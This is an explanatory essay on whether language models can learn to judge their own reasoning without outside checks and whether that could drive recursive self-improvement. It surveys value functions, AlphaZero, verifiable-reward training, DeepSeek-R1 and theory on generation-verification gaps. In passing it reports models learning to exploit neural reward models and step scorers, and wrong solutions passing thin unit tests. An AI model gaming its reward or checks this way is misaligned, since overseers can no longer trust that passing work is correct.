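# Can an AI System Learn to Judge Its Own Reasoning Without Supervision, and Would That Lead to Recursive Self-Improvement?

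## What a value function is and where its training signal comes from

Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by trial and error. A system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that it scores higher next time. The method became famous through programs that play board games, and researchers now also use it to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics and programming. The score comes from the rules in chess and from an answer key for an exam question. A research plan or an unfinished argument has neither, and few people can mark such work. So it matters whether a model could learn to judge its own reasoning as it reasons, without outside correction. If it could, it might train on its own judgements, judge better as a result, and train again.

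### Policy, reward and value

The policy is the part of a system that produces actions. A chess program's policy picks moves, and a language model's policy writes its reasoning and answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The reward is a number given for an action or a finished answer, and training tries to increase it. The value function estimates, partway through a task, the reward still to come.

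Suppose White has given up a rook for an attack on the king. The game is not over, so no reward has arrived, but a strong player can estimate that White has a 70% chance of winning. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, that estimate is a value of 0.7. Similarly, if a mathematician is halfway through a proof and the reward is 1 if the finished proof is valid and 0 if it is not, the value is the chance that this attempt will produce a valid proof. That value can drop sharply when the last remaining lemma turns out to be as hard as the original theorem, even though every line written so far is still true.

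A value is always specific to a policy, since a beginner may lose a chess position that a grandmaster would win. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) defines the value of a partly written answer as V(s) = E[R | s], the average final reward R over all the ways the policy might continue from the text so far, s. A critic is a network that learns this function. Every update to the policy changes the success rates that the critic has to estimate, as *TPPO* (2026) points out.

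A value function forecasts reward, so "value" here does not mean moral value. If reward were given for successful burglaries, a system that predicted very accurately whether a burglary would succeed would have an excellent value function. Whether the goal is a good one depends on what the reward is given for.

### How one estimate corrects another

The simplest way to train a critic is to wait until the task ends and then move every earlier estimate towards the result. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After each step it moves the estimate for the current state, s, towards the estimate for the next state, s′:

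V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward received on that step, α is the learning rate (how far to move the estimate each time), and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Qi and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets γ to 1, meaning no discount. For example, if V(s) = 0.5, V(s′) = 0.8, r = 0, α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the bracket comes to 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A tenth of that is 0.03, so the new V(s) is 0.53. The estimate goes up a little because the position led somewhere better than expected.

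In that example r was zero, so the whole correction came from another estimate, the 0.8, which may itself be wrong. The end of the game provides information about the actual result. If the next move wins, then r = 1 and no further rewards follow, so an estimate of 0.8 for the position just before it rises to 0.8 + 0.1(1 − 0.8) = 0.82. Over many games this correction spreads backwards from final positions to earlier ones. Without it, the estimates could come to agree with one another and still be wrong.

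Qi and colleagues ran into a version of this in practice. They trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematical problems that it could already solve, and at one stage the critic's targets included some of its own earlier predictions. This made the critic look much more accurate than it was. By the usual statistic, it soon fitted its targets almost perfectly, but the training of the policy stayed unstable. When they replaced those targets with the final reward actually observed, training became steadier and faster. The test was deliberately small, and every answer ended with a real reward.

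The estimate can also be written in words instead of as a number. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a language model to write its evaluation of a state. The method runs the policy a few steps ahead several times, describes what happened, and merges those descriptions with written evaluations of the states reached. The merged text becomes the new training target. This is close to what people usually mean by judging one's own reasoning, but the method still gets correction from outside the model, because the descriptions include rewards from the environment.

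### Three meanings of "without supervision"

People use the phrase "without supervision" for at least three situations, and much of the confusion about self-improving models comes from sliding between them.

| What is missing | What may still correct the system |
|---|---|
| Human labels: nobody marks the reasoning or supplies worked examples | An answer key |
| Known answers: no key exists | Something that can test a new answer, such as a proof checker, a program run or an experiment |
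| Any outside check | Nothing except the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers |

An outside check, in this sense, is any source of correctness that does not depend on the model's opinion. The strong form of the question is whether a model could improve without one, which is much harder than it first sounds. Models now routinely learn without human labels, but that is little evidence about whether they could improve without any outside check.

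### AlphaZero and the rules of the game

The best-known case of a machine learning its own value function is AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with no human games to copy. A single neural network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, which is the policy, and a number v, which is the expected result from that position. The network starts with random parameters, so it plays randomly at first.

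Before each move, the program searches ahead through simulated games. The network guides this search towards moves that look promising, and the search produces an improved set of move probabilities. The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)², the squared gap between the actual result z and the predicted result v, and to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search found. The updated network plays the next games.

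AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none.

AlphaZero learned without human labels or a list of correct values for chess positions, which nobody could have supplied. Its training signal came from an outside check at the end of every game. However confident the network had been that White stood better, checkmate against White counted as −1 for White, and training moved the estimates toward that result. The rules also gave the search a perfect simulator, so every position it examined while planning could actually arise in the game. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each kind of game and used that game's rules to score the final positions.

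A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post that compares programs like AlphaZero with language models, asks of any such scheme, "where does improvement come from?" The commenter answers that AlphaZero improves by searching over a perfect model. The tree of possible games covers all of Go, so more computation is as good as more data. A language model that learns only from another language model's opinions has no equivalent tree, and the commenter expects it to end up producing gibberish that happens to please its judge. The comment gives an argument for this but no experiment. It also leaves room for a smaller gain, in which a model reasons at length and then trains itself to reach the same answer quickly.

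### Training on answers that a program can check

Language models have no rulebook for reasoning in general, but some kinds of question have something close to one. For years developers gave models their final training with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for training that replaces this network with an automatic check. The model receives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists tasks that suit RLVR, including mathematics with symbolic checking, code with unit tests, formal proofs and games. It also warns that a model may find wrong solutions that pass the check, for instance when a program's tests cover too few cases.

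The most influential demonstration of the method is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company made its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a general language model, with no stage in between where the model imitated human-written reasoning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program rewarded attempts for being correct and for following the required layout. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. With majority voting, which means sampling several answers and taking the most common, it reached 86.7%.

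DeepSeek calls this "self-evolution", but the training relied on outside checks. Nobody labelled the reasoning, but the mathematics questions came with reference answers and the programming tasks came with tests. DeepSeek had a language model help write some of those tests, then filtered them against programs already known to be correct. The starting model had also been trained on a great deal of human-written mathematics and code. To keep the checks reliable, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to verify, and did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit them. It considers large-scale training of this kind an unsolved problem in areas without a reliable check, such as writing. R1-Zero is therefore evidence about learning without human-labelled reasoning, but it offers little evidence about whether a model can learn to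 judge its own reasoning without any outside check.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

RLVR normally uses an outcome reward, which is based on the final answer. This reward is easy to compute and hard to game if the check is sound, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it does not show which step caused success or failure. A process reward scores each step. It can catch the case that *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes, in which a model makes a mistake partway through but still reaches the right answer.

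An older experiment suggests that the extra detail helps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models picked from 500 candidate solutions to each problem, and those trained on step-level labels picked better than those trained on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. A larger reward model supplied the labels for that comparison. The approach's weak point is that it needs a source for such labels. As *VeriGate* (2026) notes, a model that scores steps is itself learned, so it can be biased and the policy can learn to exploit it.

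People often confuse process rewards with value functions. A process reward scores whether the steps so far are sound, while a value function estimates whether they will lead to a solution. Every line of an unfinished proof can be correct even if the approach will never prove the theorem. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that ordinary reward models may overlook what an incomplete solution implies for the remaining steps. It proposes a value model that learns to score incomplete solutions from the correctness of final answers alone. A value function can therefore be trained without step labels, though this one still requires knowing which final answers were correct.

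### Why common methods dropped the value function

One might expect reasoning models to learn value functions as AlphaZero did. Mostly they have not. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, that removes the critic altogether, and *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, found it in most RLVR systems of the time. The model answers the same question several times, and the training compares each answer with the others:

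advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If one of four attempts is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the model more likely to produce text like the correct attempt. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

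DeepSeek gave two reasons in *DeepSeek-R1* for dropping the critic. First, a critic is usually about as large as the model it assesses, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Second, it is hard to predict how a long piece of reasoning will end from how it begins, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote. The second reason bears directly on whether a model could judge its own unfinished reasoning, but DeepSeek's own comparison weakens it. The older method with a critic came close to GRPO once the engineers had tuned it properly, and they preferred GRPO largely because it needed less memory and computation.

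The group average, which measures how often the policy solves a question, is itself a rough estimate of value, but only for the moment before the model has written anything. It doesn't show how an attempt is going halfway through. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets the same credit, so a brilliant step and a wasted page count equally if they appear in the same correct solution. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that such baselines are generally no substitute for a critic in working out which action deserved the credit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has drawn attention to this gap.

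Critics have since become workable again. Qi and colleagues kept their critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards, trained it on observed outcomes and made other fixes. On mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, their method sampled one answer per question and matched or beat a group method that sampled 16. In some runs they also showed the critic the reference answer, which the policy never saw. On their small test set, this sped up training but raised the risk of overfitting. So value functions for language-model reasoning can be learned, at least where answers can be checked. But this work relies on the outside check as much as RLVR does, and even more when the critic sees the reference answer.

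### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Getting better through training does not by itself meet this definition.

AlphaZero meets this definition within a single board game, since a stronger network played better games, and training on those games made the network stronger still. But AlphaZero never improved its learning method, which DeepMind's engineers had written and which stayed the same throughout training.

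"AI improving itself" can refer to two different processes. One is a self-evaluation loop, in which a model's own judgements supply the reward and the model retrains on them over several rounds. This loop is recursive only if the model's judging improves along with its answers. The other is AI systems doing AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments and proposing new methods. That work has outside checks throughout, because code runs or crashes and a new model does better or worse on a test. A laboratory could automate a large part of its research without any model that judges itself reliably, and a self-evaluation loop could work for a few rounds and then stall.

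## The argument that self-judgement is the missing part of machine reasoning

The case for a self-evaluation loop comes from forum posts and interviews, mostly from 2025, rather than from any single paper. The writers and interviewees broadly agree that language models lack something people use to steer their own thinking, but they disagree about what it is, and none of them holds every part of the combined argument.

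### Generating thoughts and assessing them

Rafael Harth's LessWrong post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (2025) divides human thinking into thought generation and thought assessment. Generation is unconscious and produces the ideas that pop into your head. Assessment is conscious and deliberate, as when you mull over an idea and slowly realise that it is worse than it looked. Harth believes that the brain has specialised machinery for each, while language models have only a generator. He accepts that a model can do some assessment without a special part for it, and he considers how far it can get that way the big open question.

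He compares a language model to a clever, well-read person who isn't concentrating, and who can get the tone of a story right but muddle the details. Poor concentration matters most in sequential reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. His example is a puzzle with seven numbered cards in a circle. Four adjacent cards must each sit between two cards with the same number, and the other three must not. One solution is 0-1-0-1-0-1-2. Few people would see that at once, but many could find it by trying something, noticing why it fails and adjusting.

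Harth gave the puzzle to successive models. In April 2023 GPT-4 guessed immediately and got it wrong. After an update that June it wrote out its steps, but still usually failed. By early 2025 newer models were checking their conclusions and starting again if the check failed. DeepSeek's general-purpose model found the key idea several times but still submitted a wrong answer, which illustrates Harth's point well. The company's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle.

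He then sorts sequential reasoning into three types:

- **Type A** is sequential reasoning of any kind, including the card puzzle.
- **Type B** is reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify, such as deciding without a chess engine that a bishop belongs on a quieter square.
- **Type C** is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about. "Dietary fibre" is one, since it puts many different molecules under a single useful label.

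Every case of type C is also a case of B, and every case of B is also a case of A. Harth judged in 2025 that models could do a little of type A, were arguably worse at reasoning that is hard to verify, and were worse still at inventing concepts. He thinks concepts make long reasoning possible for people, because a good concept condenses hundreds of earlier steps into one word. A model can write a three-line proof in advanced algebra only because mathematicians had already developed the concepts it uses.

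### Discernment and the locked building

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, identifies the same gap using the history of science. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he names three ingredients of open-ended progress: generating new variations, selecting the better ones, and accumulating the results so that later work builds on them. Evolution and science both have all three.

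Byrnes asks the reader to imagine locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero also improved without new data, but the rules of chess determined who had won each game. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can give a program similar feedback by checking whether a formal proof is correct. Human mathematicians built nearly all of their subject without proof assistants. They had what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and consistent with everything else they know.

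This matters more because, as Byrnes points out, nothing like a proof assistant exists for law, military strategy, moral philosophy or running a business. In those fields, a thinker can select ideas by experiment, which means gathering new evidence, or by discernment. Evolution uses only experiment, mathematicians without proof assistants use only discernment, and most research uses both. Byrnes thinks discernment guides even experimental science, because somebody has to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means.

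He also claims that discernment can improve without ground truth to correct it. People who spend years thinking about mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important. A self-evaluation loop depends most on this claim, because a model whose judgement stayed fixed could sort its own answers for a while but would then run out of improvements it could recognise.

Byrnes acknowledges that a chatbot asked whether an idea is plausible will often give a decent answer. His complaint about the public models of January 2025 is that they could correct themselves within one conversation, but the correction did not change what they knew in the next. When a person realises that a belief makes no sense, they drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field remove their mistakes from the next textbook.

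### What Sutskever says a value function would add

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, probably gave the most widely heard version of this idea in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He argued that a value function would let a model learn before it finished a task. If the model concludes after a thousand steps that an approach is hopeless, training could immediately discourage the decision that led to it.

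Patel raised DeepSeek's doubt that anyone can predict how a half-finished piece of reasoning will end. Sutskever answered that this doubt showed a lack of faith in deep learning. He said such prediction might be difficult, but he fully expected people to use value functions in future, if they weren't already.

Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient rather than give models a new ability. He thinks that training without them could reach the same results, "just more slowly." To him, the deeper problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements, though "something important" will still be missing.

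That is a much weaker claim than the proposal needs. "More slowly" could still matter a great deal, since a method that takes a thousand times longer may be too slow to use. But the efficiency Sutskever describes comes from spreading a reward over the steps that led to it. He was not explaining where a reward would come from if nothing outside the model could grade the solution.

### The argument in four premises

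Put together, these ideas suggest an argument that none of the three men makes in full:

1. Language models already generate ideas well.
2. What holds them back is selection, meaning the ability to tell which of those ideas are good.
3. A model could learn to select by using its own sense of whether ideas are coherent.
4. A model that selected well could keep improving without new data from outside.

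The claims about generation and selection come from Harth, but he concluded that progress would be slow. Byrnes describes people selecting by coherence and improving without new data, but leaves open whether AI systems will do the same.

The bluntest statement of the conclusion comes from an older forum post about *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, a paper on training a model on its own answers. The poster noted that the model improved even when trained on questions it had made up, though by less than when trained on questions from an existing training set. The poster asked why the smaller gain should matter if the process is unsupervised and "you can just iterate on it", but also noted that the paper didn't mention repeating the process. Most of the dispute is about whether the second and third rounds work like the first.

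### Are models already good at generating ideas?

Harth says models went from subhuman to superhuman at generating thoughts within a few years. This is easy to believe for familiar kinds of problems, since a model can list twenty approaches to a programming task faster than a person can read them.

His own type C casts doubt on this premise, though. If a problem needs a concept that nobody has invented, a judge can only pick the best of the proposals it is given, and all of them may be bad. A commenter on Harth's post argued that people built up the concepts that models use, and doubted that the models of the time could have built them from scratch. Sutskever thinks models from different companies resemble one another because they all began by training on the same data, which is another reason to expect limited variety in their proposals. So I would accept the premise for problems close to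 what people have already written about and leave it open for the rest, which includes much of the research that a self-improving system would have to do.

### Is selection what holds them back?

Harth's case for a missing assessor rests on an analogy. When a commenter asked why he thinks the brain has special machinery for critical thought, he replied that his only evidence so far was how much language models resemble people who aren't paying attention. He said it was fair to reject his post on those grounds.

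Seth Herd, another writer on AI safety, agreed that assessment is a real weakness but doubted that it needs a separate module, because he saw it as the same system put to a different use. On this view, much of what is missing could come from scaffolding, the software and structured prompts around a model that can direct it to criticise a draft, compare alternatives and try again. Herd pointed to the search company Perplexity, which spent about two weeks building scaffolding that let a weaker model nearly match OpenAI's Deep Research tool. He also cited Google's AI co-scientist, which used a previous-generation model to propose medical hypotheses and prune the bad ones. He still thought models might struggle to match people at assessment, and he lengthened his own forecast to almost ten years because of this gap.

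If Herd is right that ordinary models can assess ideas when prompted properly, a self-evaluation loop has something to start from. But then the ability to assess ideas isn't really missing, and something else has to explain why models fall short.

One candidate for the missing part is learning. Harth himself notes that a model reasons by changing its temporary activations, while its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not change. A commenter thought this was the real gap and asked what good it does to assess your thoughts if you can hardly change them. Another replied that nothing in the design of current models prevents training them as they reason. The obstacles are practical, such as the cost of keeping a separate model for each customer and the risk that a model used by a business will start behaving differently. The first commenter's objection is close to Byrnes's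 point about accumulation, and it suggests that better judgement would be of limited use unless the system could also keep what it had judged to be right.

### Can coherence teach a model to judge?

On the card puzzle, coherence is enough to establish that an answer is right. A model can determine this with certainty by going round the circle and comparing each card's neighbours. Much of mathematics is like this in principle, because a proof either follows from its assumptions or it doesn't.

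Elsewhere an idea can be consistent and still be false. A detective can construct a consistent account of how the butler committed a crime when the butler was in another city. Thinking more about the account won't reveal the error, but evidence such as a train ticket might. Byrnes's definition of discernment includes consistency with existing observations, so even the purest discernment depends on evidence that somebody collected earlier. A language model has a great deal of such evidence in its training data, but in the strong version of the proposal it has no way to find out that it has misinterpreted that evidence.

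A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* suggested getting around this by giving a model a valid chain of reasoning and asking it to write a version with a mistake in it. The model would then practise finding the mistake and recovering from it, and the best examples would go into the next round of training. The commenter expected this to work as long as recognising a good output was easier than producing one.

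The idea is sensible, but it starts from reasoning already known to be valid, and the model sees that reasoning again when it decides whether the recovery worked. So it doesn't solve the hard part, which is working out which reasoning is valid.

Another participant replied that gains from this sort of training had always levelled off after two or three rounds. The participant argued that a model trained to produce only its better outputs soon can't distinguish the better ones, because they all look alike to it. This was a forum comment without a supporting experiment, and methods have changed since, but it gives a specific reason why success in one round might not carry over to the next.

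### Would improvement need no new data?

The locked building shows that people can make progress without new data, at least in mathematics. By thinking, people can work out the consequences of what they already know, and in mathematics those consequences are the whole subject. If the mathematicians were medical researchers studying a drug meant to prevent strokes, a month with paper and pens might help them design a better trial, but they couldn't find out whether the drug works without running it.

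Byrnes answers part of this well by pointing out that science has published far more data than anyone has properly analysed, and that some researchers make much more lasting progress than others from each measurement. A system with excellent judgement might therefore go a long way on existing evidence. He also imagines a cynic objecting that the fields without ground truth, such as moral philosophy and economics, are exactly the ones that have made no progress for fifty years. Byrnes calls this much too strong but concedes that it contains some truth.

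A proposal from the *Planning in LLMs* discussion seems more promising than doing without data. A model would lay out a large tree of arguments, find the uncertain premise that affected the most conclusions, and then ask a person, or run an experiment, to settle it. The model would train on the result and repeat. Because it would use its own judgement to choose what to check, a few outside checks could inform many conclusions, though the loop would still need those checks.

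Sutskever was drawn to a related idea, self-play, in which copies of a system compete with each other, because it offered a way to create models using only computation, without data. But he considers traditional self-play too narrow, and useful mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy. He thinks a form of it is now used in setups where one model looks for mistakes in another's work.

### Whether people are an example of it

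The proposal probably sounds plausible mainly because people seem to judge their own thinking without an answer key. When Patel asked how a teenager learns to drive in so few hours without a teacher correcting every move, Sutskever answered that the teenager has a value function. New drivers can tell at once how badly they are driving. Sutskever takes people's ability to learn this way as proof that a machine could.

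It may well be proof of that, but a learner driver has plenty of outside checks. The car drifts towards the kerb, the engine stalls, and the passenger gasps. Nobody labels each movement of the wheel as good or bad, so the teenager learns without labels, much as AlphaZero did. The mathematicians in the building had checks too. Teachers and colleagues had spent years finding their mistakes, and they could still find one another's.

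Sutskever suggests that emotions shape the human value function in some way that evolution hardcoded. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Byrnes similarly holds that innate reward signals train the brain's value function. Pain and hunger do not depend on what a person believes about them, so they can correct a person's reasoning without being products of it. They are imperfect, though, and Sutskever notes that hunger guides people badly now that food is abundant.

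A fair reply is that mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically, yet people learn them well. Sutskever infers that people may have a better general way of learning, and if he is right, a machine might have one too. That would make a system that needs very few outside checks more plausible. The human case offers much less support for a system that needs none, since no one has ever learned without outside checks.

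### Harth's forecast and what happened next

Harth estimated that artificial general intelligence, which he defined as a system that could outperform what a smart human can work out in ten years, was more than ten years away, perhaps fifteen. He thought the best models of early 2025 could manage about four consecutive steps of reasoning, though he admitted that his numbers were guesses. He also said that sequential reasoning might be a single trick, in which case models could go from four steps to a thousand in two years.

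The disagreement in the comments was about how quickly models would become able to do longer tasks. One commenter measured progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. The commenter put this at about an hour for software and expected it to double every four to six months. Others said they couldn't get anything like an hour's work out of the models they used. Harth thought models might learn to do one more reliable step every so many months, which would make task length grow faster than linearly but not exponentially.

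The commenter has been more accurate about software so far. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Starting from the commenter's rough figure of one hour, that is at least four doublings in about fifteen months. A forecaster who now works at METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January already felt much too conservative the following month. Given this progress, "four steps" is no longer a believable description of what these systems can do.

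In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2026) found that AI systems could often complete very large software engineering tasks when the results were easy and cheap to verify. He treats tasks that need few new ideas as a separate category, and it was very high performance on those tasks that shortened his forecasts. He also expected fairly simple improvements in scaffolding to make models significantly more useful, which is roughly what Herd had predicted. AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics, and many of the proofs that OpenAI published in October 2026 are in a form that a computer can check.

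Harth seems wrong about how fast type A reasoning would improve, at least where a program can test the result. Progress there is much weaker evidence about work that is hard to verify or needs a new concept, which is where he saw the real difficulty from the start. His date for general intelligence could still be right. But the fastest gains have come where outside checks are easiest, which counts against the view that models will soon stop needing them.

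## What theory says a self-evaluation loop needs

How far a model could improve without outside checks is partly a mathematical question, and some parts of the answer are fairly clear.

### Why consistency alone is not enough

Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards the one that follows it, plus any reward. If no reward ever arrives and the discount factor γ is 1, the estimates stop changing once V(s) equals V(s′) at every step, which is true of any constant. A model that gives every unfinished proof a 90% chance of success gets a correction of 0 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 each time, as does a model that gives every proof a 10% chance. Neither model can tell a good proof from a bad one, even though its estimates are consistent. Discounting doesn't help, because with γ = 0.99 the only constant that satisfies V(s) = γV(s′) is zero, which still gives every proof the same value.

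In ordinary training, the actual result at the end of the task rules these solutions out. In a self-evaluation loop, the model has to supply that result itself, so similar solutions become possible again. A judge that gives every finished answer full marks is also consistent. If the reward is agreement among a model's samples, the model can earn the maximum by answering "7" to every question.

Something has to tie the model's scores to the truth. Even without an answer key, a judge that does somewhat better than chance might be enough to start with. Most of the theory is about how much improvement such a judge can support and for how long.

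### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this requirement into something researchers can measure. They study a loop in which a model writes many answers to each question, scores them, and then trains on the ones it scored well. Let J(f) be the average true quality of the answers from a model f, which on a mathematics test is simply its accuracy. The generation-verification gap is

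gap(f) = J(f after selecting by its own scores) − J(f)

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 70% of the answers it keeps are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. A relative version of the gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, so going from 60% to 70% counts as a quarter of the possible gain.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for the loop to work. The model's answers to a question must vary in quality, or there are no better answers to select. Its scores for those answers must correlate with correctness. And training must reproduce the selected answers faithfully. One round of the loop raises accuracy by at least the gap minus ε, where ε is the loss from imperfect training.

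The second condition causes most of the problems. If a model tends to score wrong answers higher than correct ones, selecting by those scores makes it worse. Song and colleagues point out that a developer could detect this with a small set of questions with known answers and adjust the weighting, but that set is an outside check. J also depends on the true answers, so a model with no outside check can't measure its own gap.

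Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question. Under nearly every scoring method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics, although they answered a fair share of the questions correctly. Among larger models, when the judge reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in the original training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase would bring a similar gain. The plain gap showed no such trend. Stronger models judge better, but their mistakes are also harder to spot. When the judge was held fixed, selection helped less as the model writing the answers improved.

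The gap also depends heavily on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, selection always added less than one percentage point, even for a model that answered 41% correctly. If a model lacks a fact, such as who won a race, asking it whether its guess is right helps little.

In Sudoku, by contrast, checking a filled grid is much easier than solving the puzzle, yet only the largest models benefited from selection on four-by-four puzzles. One of them, Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, solved 9% of the puzzles without selection and 26% with it. Smaller models apparently didn't benefit because they couldn't check a grid reliably, even with explicit instructions.

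When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This supports the forum participant's claim that such gains soon level off. The gap didn't shrink noticeably more slowly in larger models than in smaller ones. After training, a single attempt was more likely to be correct, but a large batch of attempts was less likely to contain a correct answer. The judge had probably rejected some rare but correct answers, and each round left it with less variety to choose from.

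These models are old by now, and a stronger judge could start with a larger gap. That would make the first step bigger, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the loop going.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the theory of computation to explain why a model might recognise an answer that it can't reliably produce. A language model can easily calculate the probability of any complete answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But finding the most probable answer can be very hard, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

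Suppose a model begins its answer with "A" 60% of the time and with "B" 40% of the time. After "A", three continuations are equally likely, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. After "B", only one continuation is possible, so that answer has a probability of 40%. Picking the most likely token at each step produces one of the 20% answers, even though the most likely complete answer starts with "B".

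Sharpening is training that moves probability towards answers the model already rates highly. Huang and colleagues mostly analyse the simplest such rating, the log-probability of the whole answer:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and π is the original model. A new model is called sharpened if, on all but a fraction ε of questions, it puts at least 1 − δ of its probability on the answer the original model rates highest. That probability doesn't have to be close to 1, because once it exceeds one half, picking the most likely token at each step is certain to produce that answer.

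One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each question, keep the most probable and train the model on those. The model then doesn't have to repeat the sampling and selection for every new question. Across six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most probable token at each step. Huang and colleagues trained on the selected answers for some of these task and model combinations, and this kept a good part of the benefit.

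The main obstacle is what they call coverage. If a model's favourite answer comes up once in a hundred samples, it takes about a hundred samples on average to see it. If it comes up once in a billion, sampling is hopeless. They define a coefficient

C = average over questions of 1 / π(favourite answer | question)

and prove that, in the worst case, any method that can only sample answers and read off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with C. Reinforcement learning that explores deliberately can sometimes avoid this cost, but only if the set of possible models has a suitable structure.

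These theorems concern a model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. Only experiments can show whether such answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, generally assigned higher probability to correct solutions to competition mathematics problems than to incorrect ones. Sharpening makes a model give its most probable answer more often, which improves accuracy if that answer tends to be right but otherwise makes the model more reliably wrong.

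### A model of how the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to describe the whole course of such training. They track two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about the answers it gives straight off, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects after scoring several. Lower is better for both. The gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the changes:

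dU_s/dt = −αE

dU_v/dt = −βE

E is a "potential energy" that grows with the gap G, and the solution approximates E as kG − b, where k and b are constants. The coefficients α and β set how quickly answering and judging improve. If α is larger than β, answering catches up with judging, so the gap shrinks exponentially and both level off.

For example, suppose U_s starts at 10, U_v starts at 8, and b is zero. If the judge never improves (β = 0), answering improves until U_s reaches 8 and then stops. If the judge improves half as fast as the answers, the loop goes further but still stops when both U_s and U_v reach 6.

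That outcome depends on the assumption that α exceeds β. If judging improved exactly as fast as answering, the gap would never close, and in these equations progress would continue at a constant rate until the uncertainty reached zero. Recursive self-improvement would require something close to this. Sun and colleagues rule out this case by assumption, without proving it impossible, but their experiments support the assumption, since the gap narrowed during training.

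In those experiments, small Phi and Llama models trained on their own selected answers for ten rounds. Without an answer key, Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on school mathematics. Exponential curves fitted its uncertainty well. In a separate comparison, a one-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than earlier versions of the same model, as the theory predicts for a model near its limit.

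The good fit is only modest evidence for the theory, because many processes that slow to a stop look roughly exponential over ten points. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological, meaning it describes the curve without deriving it from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also a weak measure, because a model that is confidently wrong has low uncertainty too, although uncertainty fell as accuracy rose in these runs.

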